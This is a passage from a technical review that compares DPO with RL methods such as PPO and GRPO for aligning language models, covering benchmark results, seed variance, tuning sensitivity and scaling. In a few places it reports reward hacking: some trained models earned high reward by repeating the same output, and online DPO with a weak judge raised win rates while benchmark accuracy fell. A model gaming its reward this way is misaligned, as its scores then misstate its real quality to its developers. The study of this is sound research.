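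The safety result also required changes to the training data. DPO reached 55.4% safe responses when it started from a model trained only on general instructions. Fine-tuning that model on safe responses before DPO raised the figure to 71.8%. Removing preference pairs in which both responses were unsafe raised it to 80.8%, and also removing pairs in which both were safe raised it to 95.8%, though the model then became much less helpful. PPO reached 99.5% from the original starting model.

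Xu and colleagues attributed this sensitivity to the DPO loss, which does not control the probability of responses missing from the preference data. They proved that every policy PPO can reach with a learned reward model also minimises the DPO loss, but that PPO cannot reach some of the policies that minimise that loss. In a toy problem with eight prompts and eight responses, DPO raised the probability of one missing response from 0.11 to 0.23, while PPO kept such responses unlikely.

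Other early comparisons found a smaller gap. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), Ivison and colleagues varied the preference data, the algorithm, the reward model and the prompts used for PPO. PPO beat DPO by up to 2.5% in mathematics and 1.2% in general domains, while better preference data improved instruction following and truthfulness by up to 8%. These results suggest that a team with a mediocre dataset could gain more from improving its data than from switching from DPO to PPO.

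*OpenRLHF* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2024), which presents an open-source training library, compares PPO and DPO by training Llama 2 7B with each on about 200,000 preference pairs. GPT-4 preferred the PPO model to the SFT model 63.5% of the time, and the DPO model to the SFT model 60.1%. Chance could easily produce this difference, which people have cited as a win for PPO, because the test had only 160 prompts and each figure has a standard error of 3.8 points. PPO's responses were also 12% longer, and language model judges tend to favour longer responses.

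### Seventeen algorithms on one small model

In *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025) tried to remove the effect of uneven tuning by giving each of seventeen algorithms the same computing budget. They used a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and completed more than 3,500 training runs on Reddit summaries and Anthropic's dialogues about helpfulness and harmlessness. For each algorithm, after consulting its inventors, they tried three learning rates, three weights for the KL term and three values of one algorithm-specific setting.

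The best performers were IPO, DPO, REINFORCE, GRPO and best-of-N cloning, which trains the policy to imitate the best of several responses it has sampled. PPO was not among them. This fits an earlier argument by Ahmadian and colleagues (2024) that PPO is needlessly complicated for language models and that REINFORCE does better. A comparison between DPO and PPO therefore doesn't establish how DPO compares with RL in general.

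The DPO in this study was online and collected new preferences during training. The apparent draw between direct methods and RL in the ranking is therefore not evidence about DPO on a fixed dataset, which is the version most teams mean when they call DPO cheap and simple.

The final judge, a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model, compared each trained model with the SFT model on 200 prompts and was right only about 70% of the time. If its errors were random, a model that truly won 80% of comparisons would appear to win 62%, and one that truly won 70% would appear to win 58%. The standard error with 200 prompts is about 3.5 points, so a test like this can identify methods that fail but can't rank the best ones.

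The equal budget didn't guarantee good tuning either. Most algorithms did best at the lowest learning rate tested, so even lower rates might have improved them. Some methods also earned high rewards by repeating the same output, which Spangher and colleagues discovered only when they looked at win rates alongside rewards.

### Chat models that reason before they answer

By 2025, RL had become the standard way to train models that write out a chain of thought before solving a mathematical problem. In *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025) applied the same idea to ordinary requests, such as outlining an essay or planning meals, where no program can check the answer. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on about 7,500 real user prompts, starting from both the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of each. DPO, PPO and GRPO all used the same 8-billion-parameter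 reward model.

The table shows the averages for the four models that reasoned before answering and had SFT before preference training. The chat row combines three benchmarks that language models judge. One of these has a scale from −100 to 100, which is why the numbers are low. IFEval uses a program to check whether models follow explicit instructions such as "do not use commas".

| Test | SFT | DPO | PPO | GRPO |
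|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 17.7 | 26.1 | 32.9 | 38.3 |
| IFEval | 62.8 | 59.2 | 53.5 | 50.1 |
| MATH-500 | 46.3 | 48.0 | 47.8 | 48.5 |

GRPO scored 12 points higher than DPO in chat. Across the study's seven main benchmarks, which also covered creative writing and general knowledge, it scored about five points higher than DPO and one or two higher than PPO. On IFEval the order reversed, and the method with the best chat scores lowered performance the most. Bhaskar and colleagues attribute this to the reward model, which can't reliably detect whether a response has followed a specific instruction. An algorithm that optimizes this reward more effectively will also lose more of whatever the reward doesn't measure.

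Some of GRPO's lead in chat may come from its settings. The KL coefficient was 0.001 for PPO and GRPO, while DPO used a β of 0.1, so the RL runs could move much further from the starting model. The researchers say they didn't tune the settings extensively. A comparison at equal distance from the starting model might have narrowed the gap on both chat and IFEval.

The methods also trained on different data. For DPO, the team sampled eight responses to each prompt from the starting model, scored them with the reward model and used the resulting pairs for the entire run. These pairs matched the model at first but became outdated as it changed. PPO and GRPO trained on new responses throughout.

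This mattered most when the team skipped SFT. Starting from the pretrained Llama, DPO raised the average chat score only from −28.7 to −21.1, while GRPO reached 15.6. A pretrained model probably writes few good answers in its first eight attempts. GRPO can make a slightly better answer more common and then improve on it in the next batch, but DPO can't do this with a fixed set of pairs. PPO was erratic here, reaching 13.4 with Llama but leaving the pretrained Qwen's score roughly unchanged.

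### DPO followed by RL

*Olmo 3* (2025), from the Allen Institute for AI, describes open models trained with SFT, then DPO, then RL, and reports their scores after every stage. The models come in two sizes, 7 and 32 billion parameters, and each size has Think models that write out their reasoning and Instruct models that answer directly. The RL stage used GRPO with several modifications. Programs checked the answers in mathematics, code and instruction following, and a language model scored the general chat responses.

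Each cell gives the scores after SFT, DPO and RL, in that order. IFBench tests how well models follow kinds of instructions not used in training, AIME 2025 tests mathematics, and AlpacaEval 2 tests chat.

| Test | Think 7B | Think 32B | Instruct 7B | Instruct 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 77.9, 75.9, 88.2 | 83.9, 80.6, 89.0 | 81.7, 82.0, 85.6 | 87.7, 87.3, 88.8 |
| IFBench | 30.0, 28.3, 41.6 | 37.0, 34.4, 47.6 | 27.4, 29.3, 32.3 | 29.7, 36.3, 39.7 |
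| AIME 2025 | 57.6, 62.7, 64.6 | 66.2, 70.7, 72.5 | 7.2, 20.4, 32.5 | 8.2, 23.3, 57.9 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 43.9, 50.6, 52.1 | 69.1, 78.6, 74.2 | 21.8, 43.3, 40.9 | 42.2, 69.7, 59.8 |

In the Think models, RL added 8 to 13 points on the instruction-following tests IFEval and IFBench, after DPO had slightly lowered both scores. (*Olmo 3* gives a second IFEval score for the 32-billion-parameter Think model after DPO, 82.3, which would make the smallest gain about 7 points.) The Instruct models gained only 1.5 to 4 points from RL. The IFBench gains are better evidence of a general improvement, because RL's training prompts contained the same kinds of instruction as IFEval, each with a program to check it.

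On AlpacaEval, which measures chat quality, however, DPO raised scores by 7 to 28 points, and RL then lowered them in three of the four models. The developers later extended the RL run of the 32-billion-parameter Think model from 750 to 2,300 steps. Its IFBench score rose from 47.6 to 68.1, but its AlpacaEval score fell to 69.1, the same as after SFT.

Scores by stage don't show what RL would have achieved without DPO. To test this, the team ran the final RL recipe for the 7-billion-parameter Think model twice, once starting from the SFT model and once from the DPO model, and averaged the scores on ten benchmarks.

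| Training | Average | IFEval | LiveCodeBench (programming) | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 70.1 | 77.9 | 67.8 | 57.6 |
| SFT, RL | 71.9 | 82.8 | 70.7 | 62.4 |
| SFT, DPO | 72.7 | 75.9 | 75.1 | 62.7 |
| SFT, DPO, RL | 74.1 | 82.3 | 73.4 | 64.2 |

DPO alone scored slightly higher on average than RL alone. It did better even on programming, where RL had a program to check its answers. Each score comes from one run, so the 0.8-point difference means little, but the result still counts somewhat against the view that DPO is only a cheaper, inferior substitute for RL.

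DPO had help from a stronger model. The preference pairs came from two Qwen models, and the larger one, which wrote the chosen responses, averaged 83.2 on the same ten benchmarks. But imitation of a stronger model can't explain the gain. Further SFT on the chosen responses lowered an earlier version of the Olmo model from 70.3 to 64.5, while DPO on the full pairs raised it to 72.9, so the model was still learning from the contrast between good and bad reasoning after the good examples alone had stopped helping.

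RL used the model's own attempts and a score for each. The two stages therefore draw on different information, which may be why they combine well. The DPO result may not apply to a developer whose model is the best available, because that developer has no stronger model to take the chosen responses from.

### Fresh responses

The most common explanation for RL's lead is that it trains on fresh responses from the policy. *Understanding the Performance Gap between Online and Offline Alignment Algorithms* (Tang et al., 2024) compared online and offline training at equal KL divergence from the starting model, and online training did better. Neither the quality of the offline data nor its coverage of possible responses explained the gap by itself. The gap persisted with larger policies and with a different type of loss.

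They also found that offline training produced policies better at telling which of two responses was preferred, while online training produced policies better at writing responses. DPO can therefore fit its labels well without improving the model's responses to the same degree. Rafailov and colleagues likewise found a weak relationship between DPO's loss and its win rate in their over-optimisation experiments.

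Tajwar and colleagues (2024) found in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* that fresh responses help most when the starting model rarely gives the best responses. A dataset sampled from that model will contain few of the best responses, but an online method can move the model toward them in stages. Suppose that good explanations of inflation use a worked example and that the model includes one in 2% of its answers. Most pairs in a fixed dataset would contain no worked example. If an online method raises the share to 10%, its next batch will contain five times as many worked examples.

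The same study found that lowering the probability of bad responses had a separate benefit. An experiment with image generators in *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) fits both findings. Online DPO, which compares images generated by the model during training, beat offline DPO, which uses an existing dataset, on all five automatic measures of image quality. But when the model was simply trained to imitate images, the preferred images in the existing dataset worked much better than its own because they were generally of higher quality.

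Training on responses the model has just generated also exposes errors that a fixed dataset never contains. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) covers a narrow task in which the model's output must follow a strict format. Models trained using offline DPO with a low β often broke the format. Those trained using GRPO followed it every time, even with no KL penalty, because any malformed response they generated during training received a reward of −1.

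But the Olmo 3 results show that training can succeed without the model's own responses. Qwen models wrote both responses in every Think pair, and DPO still improved Olmo's reasoning. It seems to matter more that the two responses differ in a way the model can learn from. Sampling from the current model is one reliable way to find such differences.

### A reward that is easier to learn than a policy

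In ordinary RLHF, the reward model that scores new responses is trained on the same preference pairs that DPO could have used. Its scores therefore add no information about people's preferences beyond what is in those pairs. Why, then, should it help to train a reward model first?

In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy and colleagues (2025) proved that RL and direct methods lead to the same result if the reward model and the policy can express equivalent sets of solutions. Their explanation for the gap in practice is that judging a response is often simpler than writing one. A simple reward function takes relatively few labels to learn, and RL then only has to consider policies that are best under some such function. DPO searches all the policies the network can express, including complicated ones that happen to fit the labels, so it needs more data to find a good one.

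For example, suppose labellers prefer summaries that mention how a story ended. A reward model only has to learn to detect that feature. It can then score any number of new summaries, including those of stories outside the preference data, and RL can use the scores to train the language model to write summaries with that feature. DPO has to learn the right change in word probabilities from the recorded summaries alone.

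To test this, Swamy and colleagues trained summarisation models both offline and online with the same DPO loss, so that the algorithm couldn't cause the difference. Online training did better, but its advantage disappeared when they had the models write only two-word summaries, which are hardly easier to judge than to write. Their theory predicts this result, while an explanation based only on fresh responses does not.

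The theory by Swamy and colleagues concerns the quality of the policy, so the graph puzzle by Razin, Lin and colleagues doesn't contradict it, even though the puzzle showed that DPO can learn to judge routes without learning to generate valid ones. In the puzzle, DPO produced an almost perfect implicit reward but a useless policy. RL would not have fixed the policy, because a policy that never generates a valid route never receives a reward for one.

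If this theory is right, RL's advantage should shrink with more preference data and depend on how well the reward model generalises. The evidence on reward models is mixed. Ivison and colleagues found that larger reward models improved PPO's results in mathematics by up to 5% but made little difference elsewhere.

### How far online DPO closes the gap

In Xu and colleagues' dialogue experiments, iterative DPO closed about 60% of the gap between offline DPO and PPO, as scored by the independent reward model. PPO still won more of the comparisons judged by GPT-4, 36% to 28%, with the rest ties. Online DPO and IPO performed strongly in the seventeen-algorithm comparison, which suggests that with small models and careful tuning, the remaining difference may be too small to measure.

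Safety is harder to judge with one number, because a model can score well on safety and still be less helpful. Four rounds of iterative DPO raised the share of safe responses to 99.9%, slightly above PPO's 99.5%, but the model was still much less helpful than PPO's and slightly less helpful than the SFT model.

Results on tasks of taste also depend heavily on the labeller, because online DPO can exploit a poor one just as PPO can. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested online DPO on models of up to 7 billion parameters, with several judges as labellers. With a weak judge, some models won more than 90% of comparisons with their SFT versions while their accuracy on standard benchmarks fell by more than ten points. With a stronger reward model as judge, Qwen 3 1.7B won only 50% to 60%, and such trade-offs were generally milder. The paper also tested selecting the most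 informative pairs for labelling, but random selection worked about as well, probably because responses from the current policy are already varied and relevant.

On programming tasks, iterative DPO left Code Llama below its SFT starting point at 7, 13 and 34 billion parameters, even though programming should suit online DPO better because tests provide almost perfect labels. PPO was also slightly below SFT at the smallest size, but well above it at the largest. Li saw a similar reversal on school mathematics, where RL trailed the best offline methods at 0.5 billion parameters and led at 1.5 billion. RL can reinforce correct answers only if the model sometimes finds them, which larger models do more often.

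The way Xu and colleagues built their pairs may have contributed to DPO's poor result. They sampled five programs for each problem, and if none passed the tests, they used a correct solution from the dataset as the chosen response. On hard problems, DPO was therefore often comparing the model's own code with somebody else's. Wu and colleagues got nearly the full benefit of GRPO on checkable problems with only two rollouts per prompt, so pairwise comparison itself is not the obstacle.

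RL can also continue for much longer with a checker than with a learned reward, because a checker stays reliable as the policy drifts. The Olmo developers stopped the extended RL run after 2,300 steps because they were short of computing power, and the model's scores had not yet levelled off.

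## How reproducible are the results of each approach?

A result can be reproducible in three ways. The same program may produce it again with a different seed, the number that determines the random choices in a training run. Another team may reproduce it by following the published description. If the result is a ranking of methods, it may also hold for other models and tasks.

Direct methods are simpler to rerun than RL because they have fewer parts and generate no text during training. But the evidence doesn't show that their results are more reproducible across seeds, settings or model sizes. Some direct methods vary less between seeds than RL, and others vary more. DPO can be very sensitive to its settings, and rankings of direct methods change with model size.

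### Rebuilding OpenAI's PPO pipeline

Stiennon and colleagues described their PPO pipeline for summaries in 2020, but four years later open groups still found OpenAI's RLHF work hard to reproduce. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) explain that small implementation details can decide whether training is stable, answers to general instructions are hard to evaluate, and each run takes a long time. They chose to rebuild the summarisation work because summaries are short, which makes training faster, and because a bad summary usually has an obvious fault, such as an invented fact, which makes evaluation easier.

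Huang and colleagues still had to get the details of the program right, and they list 25 of them. Even with OpenAI's paper, its released model and some of its code, they had to guess in places. The paper gives a million rollouts for PPO, but the dataset has only 116,722 training posts, so they assumed that OpenAI had gone through the posts about eight and a half times, reshuffling them each time. They also inferred that OpenAI had given unfinished summaries a fixed score of −1, because the released model always ended its summaries within 48 tokens.

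The paper and the code seem to differ on the size of the random starting weights in the reward model's last layer. The size is 1/(d + 1) in the paper and 1/√(d + 1) in the code, where d is the width of the network. Huang and colleagues call this a typo, but the two agree if the paper's figure is the variance and the code's is the standard deviation. A reader who took the paper's figure for the standard deviation would start a network of width 2,048 with weights 45 times too small.

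Other details on the list concern shortcuts that cause unnoticed errors. For example, many programs pad short texts with the end-of-text token so that all the texts in a batch have the same length. The SFT loss ignores padding, so it also ignores the real end of each summary, and the model often fails to stop. With a separate padding token, the final models learned to end their summaries.

Dropout randomly switches off parts of a network during training, so the same token gets a different probability each time the program calculates it. PPO's ratio ρ then differs from 1 before the policy has changed, and the KL penalty becomes unreliable. Huang and colleagues turned dropout off at every stage.

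They also followed OpenAI in starting the critic as a copy of the reward model. This can make PPO collapse when training on long chains of thought, so a detail from one training setup can make another fail.

Huang and colleagues tested only one of the PPO details, reward whitening, by training with and without it. Whitening divides the rewards in each batch by their standard deviation. It made the summaries shorter, and the judge, GPT-3.5, preferred them less often. Among summaries of similar length, whitening made little difference to the judge's preference. For the most part, the list of details records what worked and doesn't measure how much each detail contributed.

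The rebuilt pipeline worked. The team trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, using one learning rate for SFT, reward modelling and PPO, whereas OpenAI had tuned each stage separately. As model size increased, reward model accuracy on held-out pairs rose from 62.8% to 66.9% to 68.9%, and the final summaries improved. In comparisons judged by GPT-3.5, the best 6.9-billion-parameter model's summaries beat human-written ones nearly 80% of the time.

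They reproduced the improvement with model size that Stiennon and colleagues had reported. They did not reproduce OpenAI's original scores, and could not have, because they used different base models and a language model instead of human judges. Their two larger models beat OpenAI's released 1.3-billion-parameter model, but both are more than twice its size.

### What a change of seed does

Huang and colleagues ran the whole pipeline with four seeds at each model size. At 1 billion parameters, whether PPO worked depended on the seed. Two of the four policies reached KL divergences of about 50 and 85 from the SFT model, and GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries to human-written ones less than 20% of the time. One of these summaries starts with "Mybestfriendrecentlyblockedmeinsocialmedia". Yet these two runs reached higher values of the RLHF objective than the other two, so a team that used training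 logs to choose between runs would have kept the two failed runs.

A weak reward model may be part of the reason. The smallest reward model agreed with GPT-3.5 on only about 40% of pairs, compared with 73% and 77% for the two larger models.

In the same study, Huang and colleagues trained DPO models on the same pairs, in the same order. The implicit reward was consistently less accurate than the reward model on held-out pairs, at all three sizes and with all four seeds. Many of those pairs came from models that had produced none of the training data, so the result fits the finding by Lin and colleagues that implicit rewards do worse on unfamiliar data.

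In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) ran PPO and GRPO with five seeds on two tasks. One was to make the 7-billion-parameter model Zephyr respond safely to harmful prompts, and the other was to improve the summaries of a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model. Each run produces a curve of reward gained against KL divergence from the starting model, and the table gives the area under it. The last two columns are calculated from the five areas.

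| Task and method | Seed 42 | Seed 43 | Seed 44 | Seed 45 | Seed 46 | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety, PPO | 4.8 | 5.1 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.1 | 5.00 | 0.12 |
| Safety, GRPO | 3.8 | 4.1 | 4.2 | 4.1 | 4.2 | 4.08 | 0.16 |
| Summaries, PPO | 1.7 | 2.3 | 2.2 | 2.3 | 2.4 | 2.18 | 0.28 |
| Summaries, GRPO | 1.3 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.70 | 0.25 |

No run failed. The standard deviation is 2% to 4% of the mean for safety and 13% to 15% for summaries, where the model is much smaller. Seed 42 gave the lowest score in every row. If the rows were independent, a single seed would score lowest in all of them less than 1% of the time, so something other than luck in training may have differed for that seed.

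PPO had the larger area with every seed, but this doesn't make it the better method, because the area also grows when a run moves further from its starting model. When Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared the highest reward reached within a fixed range of KL divergence, GRPO's best run beat PPO's on both tasks.

Li comes closest to a direct comparison, using the same software for every method. The seed table gives the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy on GSM8K over three seeds, but it leaves out DPO. SGRPO is a form of GRPO.

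| Method | Lowest | Highest | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPO | 52.0 | 52.5 | 0.5 |
| SGRPO | 57.5 | 58.6 | 1.1 |
| SFT | 53.9 | 55.2 | 1.3 |
| DPO | 48.2 | 49.6 | 1.4 |
| SimPO | 36.9 | 41.1 | 4.2 |
| KTO | 48.9 | 53.2 | 4.3 |

DPO and the RL method varied by about the same amount. Three runs are too few to measure the spread precisely, but these results give no evidence that direct methods as a class vary less.

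The scores for SFT and the direct methods in this table come from Li's second attempt. In the first, changing the seed had almost no effect. Supervised training that starts from an existing model makes few random choices apart from the order of the examples. PyTorch's DistributedSampler shuffles the examples with its own seed, which stays at 0 unless the program sets it, and Li's program didn't. As a result, DPO at 1.5 billion parameters scored exactly 51.18% with each of three seeds.

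After correcting the fault, Li got 49.58%, 49.43% and 48.22%, all lower than the 51.18% that had come up three times in a row. SimPO's repeated score was also higher than all of its corrected ones. A team could easily have taken three identical scores for an unusually reliable result. Li suspects that other studies with distributed training contain the same error.

With offline direct methods, a run can repeat exactly if the code, data and order of examples stay the same, which helps when looking for bugs. RL runs are harder to repeat exactly because the policy samples new text throughout training. But exact repetition does not show how a method would perform with a different order of examples.

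### How much depends on the settings

Monteiro Paes and colleagues also calculated the highest reward that any method could reach at a given KL divergence from the reference model. They used the formula for the best policy, which is also the formula DPO is derived from. In the earlier example with three responses, rewards of 0, 1 and 2 and a β of 1, the average reward is 0.70 for the reference model and 1.35 for the best policy. This gain of 0.65 is the largest possible at that KL divergence.

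They proved that this gain always equals β times the sum of two KL divergences, one from the best policy to the reference model and the other in reverse. In the example, these are 0.32 and 0.33.

A program can estimate the limit without training anything. It samples many responses from the starting model, scores them with the reward model, and weights each in proportion to e^(reward/β). About a thousand responses per prompt were usually enough.

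The next table compares the limit with the lowest and highest reward gains for PPO, GRPO and DPO in a search over settings such as β and the learning rate.

| | Safety, Zephyr 7B | Summaries, Pythia 1B |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretical limit | 2.76 | 0.387 |
| Best-of-N sampling | 2.72 | 0.385 |
| GRPO | 1.89 to 2.12 (13 runs) | 0.18 to 0.28 (15 runs) |
| PPO | 0.92 to 2.08 (13 runs) | 0.01 to 0.21 (15 runs) |
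| DPO | 0.51 to 1.69 (18 runs) | 0.04 to 0.22 (18 runs) |

All three training methods fell well short of the limit. The best GRPO runs reached 77% of it on safety and 73% on summaries. PPO's best reached 75% and 55%, and DPO's 61% and 56%. The two best PPO runs on summaries were so noisy that the team left them out of its main comparison. Best-of-N sampling came very close to the limit, but only by generating up to almost 10,000 responses per prompt.

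DPO is at a disadvantage in this test. PPO and GRPO were trained using the same reward model that produced the final scores, while DPO was trained only on preference pairs. Some of DPO's shortfall may come from differences between those pairs and the reward model.

The ranges do not show that GRPO is the least sensitive to its settings. The DPO search covered a tenfold range of learning rates, while the GRPO search on safety covered a 2.5-fold range and looks like a search around values already known to work. Chance also affected the GRPO figures. Two of the safety runs are listed with identical settings, yet one gained 2.10 and the other 1.91. That difference of 0.19 is most of the gap between the best and worst runs in the search.

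DPO's results depended heavily on the learning rate, and the best rate differed between the two tasks. The best safety run used the lowest rate, 0.0000001. Raising it tenfold with everything else unchanged cut the gain from 1.69 to 0.52. For summaries, the same low rate produced the six worst of the 18 runs. A team that copied the settings from a successful DPO run on another model could get a third or less of the possible improvement, even with no errors in its code.

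All three methods fall well short of the reward they could reach, so a published score partly reflects how well one team tuned its runs. Tuning also makes comparisons between direct methods less reliable. Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues (2024) report in *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO* that researchers commonly tune their new method but leave the baseline at default settings.

Ahrabian and colleagues searched over settings for three direct methods: DPO, SimPO and LN-DPO, a version of DPO that divides each log-ratio by the length of the response. They trained Microsoft's Phi-3 Medium on one set of safety data and tested it on prompts from another. A separate reward model scored the responses.

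At their best settings, the methods were nearly equal. SimPO's average score was 2.7% above DPO's, and DPO won 47.5% of direct comparisons with SimPO. At the 75th percentile of each hyperparameter search, DPO's win rate fell to 44.3%. Many DPO runs hardly improved on the SFT model. Lower values of β tended to improve DPO's scores but also made them more erratic, and 0.05 was the best compromise.

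For a team that can do only a few runs, the typical result matters more than the best one, and this favours SimPO. But the search covered a wider range of β for DPO, where the largest value was 50 times the smallest, than for SimPO, where it was only two and a half times. Ahrabian and colleagues say they widened each range until the results levelled off or became extremely variable. This is reasonable, but a team that already knows a sensible β for DPO would get fewer bad runs.

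The study includes no RL method, so it can't show whether direct methods need less tuning than RL. Most teams would also find it nearly impossible to check the results, since the experiments took about 86,000 GPU-hours.

### Do rankings hold at other model sizes?

Most comparisons of methods use one or two model sizes. Spangher and colleagues compared seventeen algorithms at one size, so their study couldn't have detected a ranking that changes with size. Li's study, of about 240 runs, was designed to detect such changes. It tested eight methods on Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, and also compared DPO with 19 alternatives at one size.

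The preference pairs came from the models' own answers to 7,473 school mathematics problems, a kind of task on which RLVR can also be used. No human preferences were involved, so the results may not apply to conversation.

The table shows accuracy on GSM8K. Under strict scoring, an answer counts only if it is in the expected format. The last column uses a looser rule, under which the answer can appear anywhere in the response.

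| Method | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | 7B, loose scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 19.6 | 31.2 | 10.7 | 75.8 | |
| SFT | 34.0 | 54.4 | 18.4 | 76.4 | 80.3 |
| DPO | 34.0 | 49.1 | 14.4 | 83.9 | 85.0 |
| IPO | 34.5 | 52.2 | | 81.4 | 83.1 |
| KTO | 33.8 | 51.2 | 15.3 | 80.2 | 82.5 |
| SimPO | 26.1 | 38.7 | 6.9 | 85.8 | 81.0 |
| SGRPO | 32.5 | 58.0 | | | |

Li's main finding is that the ranking reverses between 3 and 7 billion parameters, with SimPO moving from last to first and SFT from first to last.

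SimPO's rise depends on the scoring rule. Under loose scoring at 7 billion parameters, DPO ranks first and SimPO ranks fourth of the five methods. Li explains the reversal by noting that SimPO's strength at this size lies in well-formatted answers. But this also means that SimPO did not become the best method at solving the problems.

Formatting distorts the results at 3 billion parameters even more. The starting model scored 10.7% under strict scoring and 62.9% under loose scoring. In Li's original runs at that size, training with SFT, DPO or SimPO lowered the loose score to between 41% and 44%, a drop of about 20 points.

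The scores at 7 billion parameters also predate Li's correction to the sampler. The study's table reports a standard deviation of zero for SFT, DPO and SimPO at this size, which is what the fault would produce, so each method effectively has one run. GSM8K has 1,319 test problems, so a score near 85% has a standard error of about one point even without variation in training. SimPO's two-point lead over DPO could therefore be due to chance.

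Li's comparison of 20 losses set SimPO's β to 0.1, which may have handicapped it. Ahrabian and colleagues took their range of 1.0 to 2.5 from earlier work on SimPO, and recommend 1.0 or 1.5. Li writes that the comparison used each method's published default settings, but that seems not to be true of SimPO. Its poor results at small sizes may be weak evidence of how it performs when used as its developers intended.

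A difference in training method could also have caused the reversal. Li trained the 7-billion-parameter models with LoRA and the smaller ones by updating all their weights. Li also ran LoRA at 3 billion parameters and got much the same ranking as full training had given. This makes LoRA an unlikely cause, but Li could not test full training at 7 billion parameters because it was too large for the hardware.

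These objections apply less to a smaller reversal, between SFT and DPO. SFT beat DPO by 5.3 points at 1.5 billion parameters, but at 7 billion DPO beat SFT by 7.4 points under one scoring rule and 4.7 under the other. The choice of test problems can't explain gaps this large. A team that chose its method by testing a small, cheap model could therefore have chosen the wrong one for a larger model.

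### Twenty losses and no winner

Li's finding that none of the 19 alternatives significantly improved on DPO is weaker evidence than it sounds. DPO's scores had a standard deviation of 2.27 points over five seeds. If an alternative varies as much, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of

2.27 × √(1/5 + 1/5) = 1.4 points.

Such an alternative would need to lead by about six points to meet Li's strict threshold for significance (p < 0.0026). Li states that the design had an 80% chance of detecting a one-point gain, but in fact it would nearly always miss one.

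Eleven of the 19 scored higher than DPO on average, five of them by more than two points. Some of these gains may be real. The study can't support Li's estimate that the choice of loss makes a difference of only about one point.

DPO's spread is itself a puzzle. The original DPO runs at this size were identical, with a spread of zero. In the comparison of 20 losses the spread was 2.27 points, and in the corrected runs it was 0.61. Li reports that 12 of the 20 losses still gave exactly the same final training loss with every seed while the other eight did not, but does not explain why DPO's accuracy should vary in one set of runs and not in another. (The figure of 0.61 is also slightly low. The usual formula for a sample of three gives 0.75.)

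If DPO's true spread is 0.75 points, the leads of IPO and ORPO in the comparison would both be significant even under the strict rule. IPO also beat DPO in the corrected runs, where its worst score (52.0%) was above DPO's best (49.6%). ORPO may lead because most of its loss is ordinary imitation (SFT), and SFT alone beat DPO at this size.

DPO outperformed IPO at 7 billion parameters, so neither result is a reason to switch to IPO in general. Teams choosing among DPO and related methods still have little evidence to guide their choice, except that some of these methods can do much worse with the wrong settings.

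The results varied more between the RL losses. Li tried three versions of GRPO at 1.5 billion parameters. SGRPO, which applies its loss token by token, reached 58.0%. The other two work at the level of whole sentences, and after one pass through the data GSPO had reached 39.6% and CISPO 5.2%, far below the starting model. CISPO's KL divergence had become an invalid number, so its score may reflect a fault in the program or its settings more than the method. Somebody who implemented "GRPO" from a short description could have built any of the three.

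Li also tested whether the ranking carries over to other tasks. On MATH, which has harder problems than GSM8K, five of the methods scored between 26.5% and 27.0% at 1.5 billion parameters. With 5,000 problems, the standard error of each score is about 0.6 points, which is larger than the gap between first and last. Li describes SimPO's rise from fifth to second and SGRPO's fall from first to fourth as another reversal, but the scores are too close to establish a ranking. The scores on three general benchmarks were just as close, so training on school mathematics gave none of the methods a measurable advantage on other tasks.

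### Rerunning complete open recipes

Huang and colleagues had to reconstruct parts of OpenAI's recipe. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) publishes far more for its Olmo models, including the training data, the code and the model after each stage. Two outside teams have rerun Olmo's post-training stages, though both did so to find out whether someone can tell from a model which texts it was trained on.

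*WildTrace* (Zhang, Liu and Wei, 2026) reran the three training stages of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct model: SFT on 2.15 million examples, DPO on 260,000 preference pairs and RL with GRPO on 170,000 prompts. The scores are percentages.

| Test | After SFT | After DPO | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 60.0 | 77.8 | 89.8 |
| HumanEvalPlus (programming) | 63.4 | 68.9 | 76.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 31.8 | 38.9 | 41.4 |
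| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 3.3 | 26.7 | 40.0 |

The scores rise at every stage. Ai2's own 7-billion-parameter Instruct model also improved at every stage on the following year's AIME problems. Zhang and colleagues report that the reward rose steadily in the RL stage and training did not collapse.

This is stronger evidence that each stage can be reproduced than that the whole chain can be. The DPO run started from Ai2's published SFT model and the RL run from Ai2's published DPO model, so a fault in an early stage could not have carried over into a later one. The team also chose some settings to suit its own hardware and held back a small part of the data for testing.

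In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) ran Ai2's whole official post-training recipe of SFT, DPO and two stages of RLVR on two versions of the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2. The versions differed only in a few thousand documents added late in pretraining. Ai2 had released enough for them to rebuild the exact order of the data in the last part of pretraining and check it.

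Banaei and colleagues needed two models to go through identical post-training, so they trained both on the same data in the same order, with the same seeds. Their work shows that outsiders can carry out the recipe, but it doesn't test how much the result depends on the seed. They measured the traces that documents leave in a model, which doesn't show whether its answers are as good as those of Ai2's published version.

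Both teams completed the RL stages as well as the DPO stage. An outside group with the necessary hardware can evidently run RL once a developer has published the data, code and intermediate models.

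## What does each approach cost, and how fast can a team iterate?

In four recent projects that used both methods, the full RL stage took about 5 to 145 times as many GPU-hours as DPO. Most of the extra time is spent generating text. Memory matters less than it did when PPO was the standard RL method. The preference labels that DPO depends on can cost more than the training run.

### Memory

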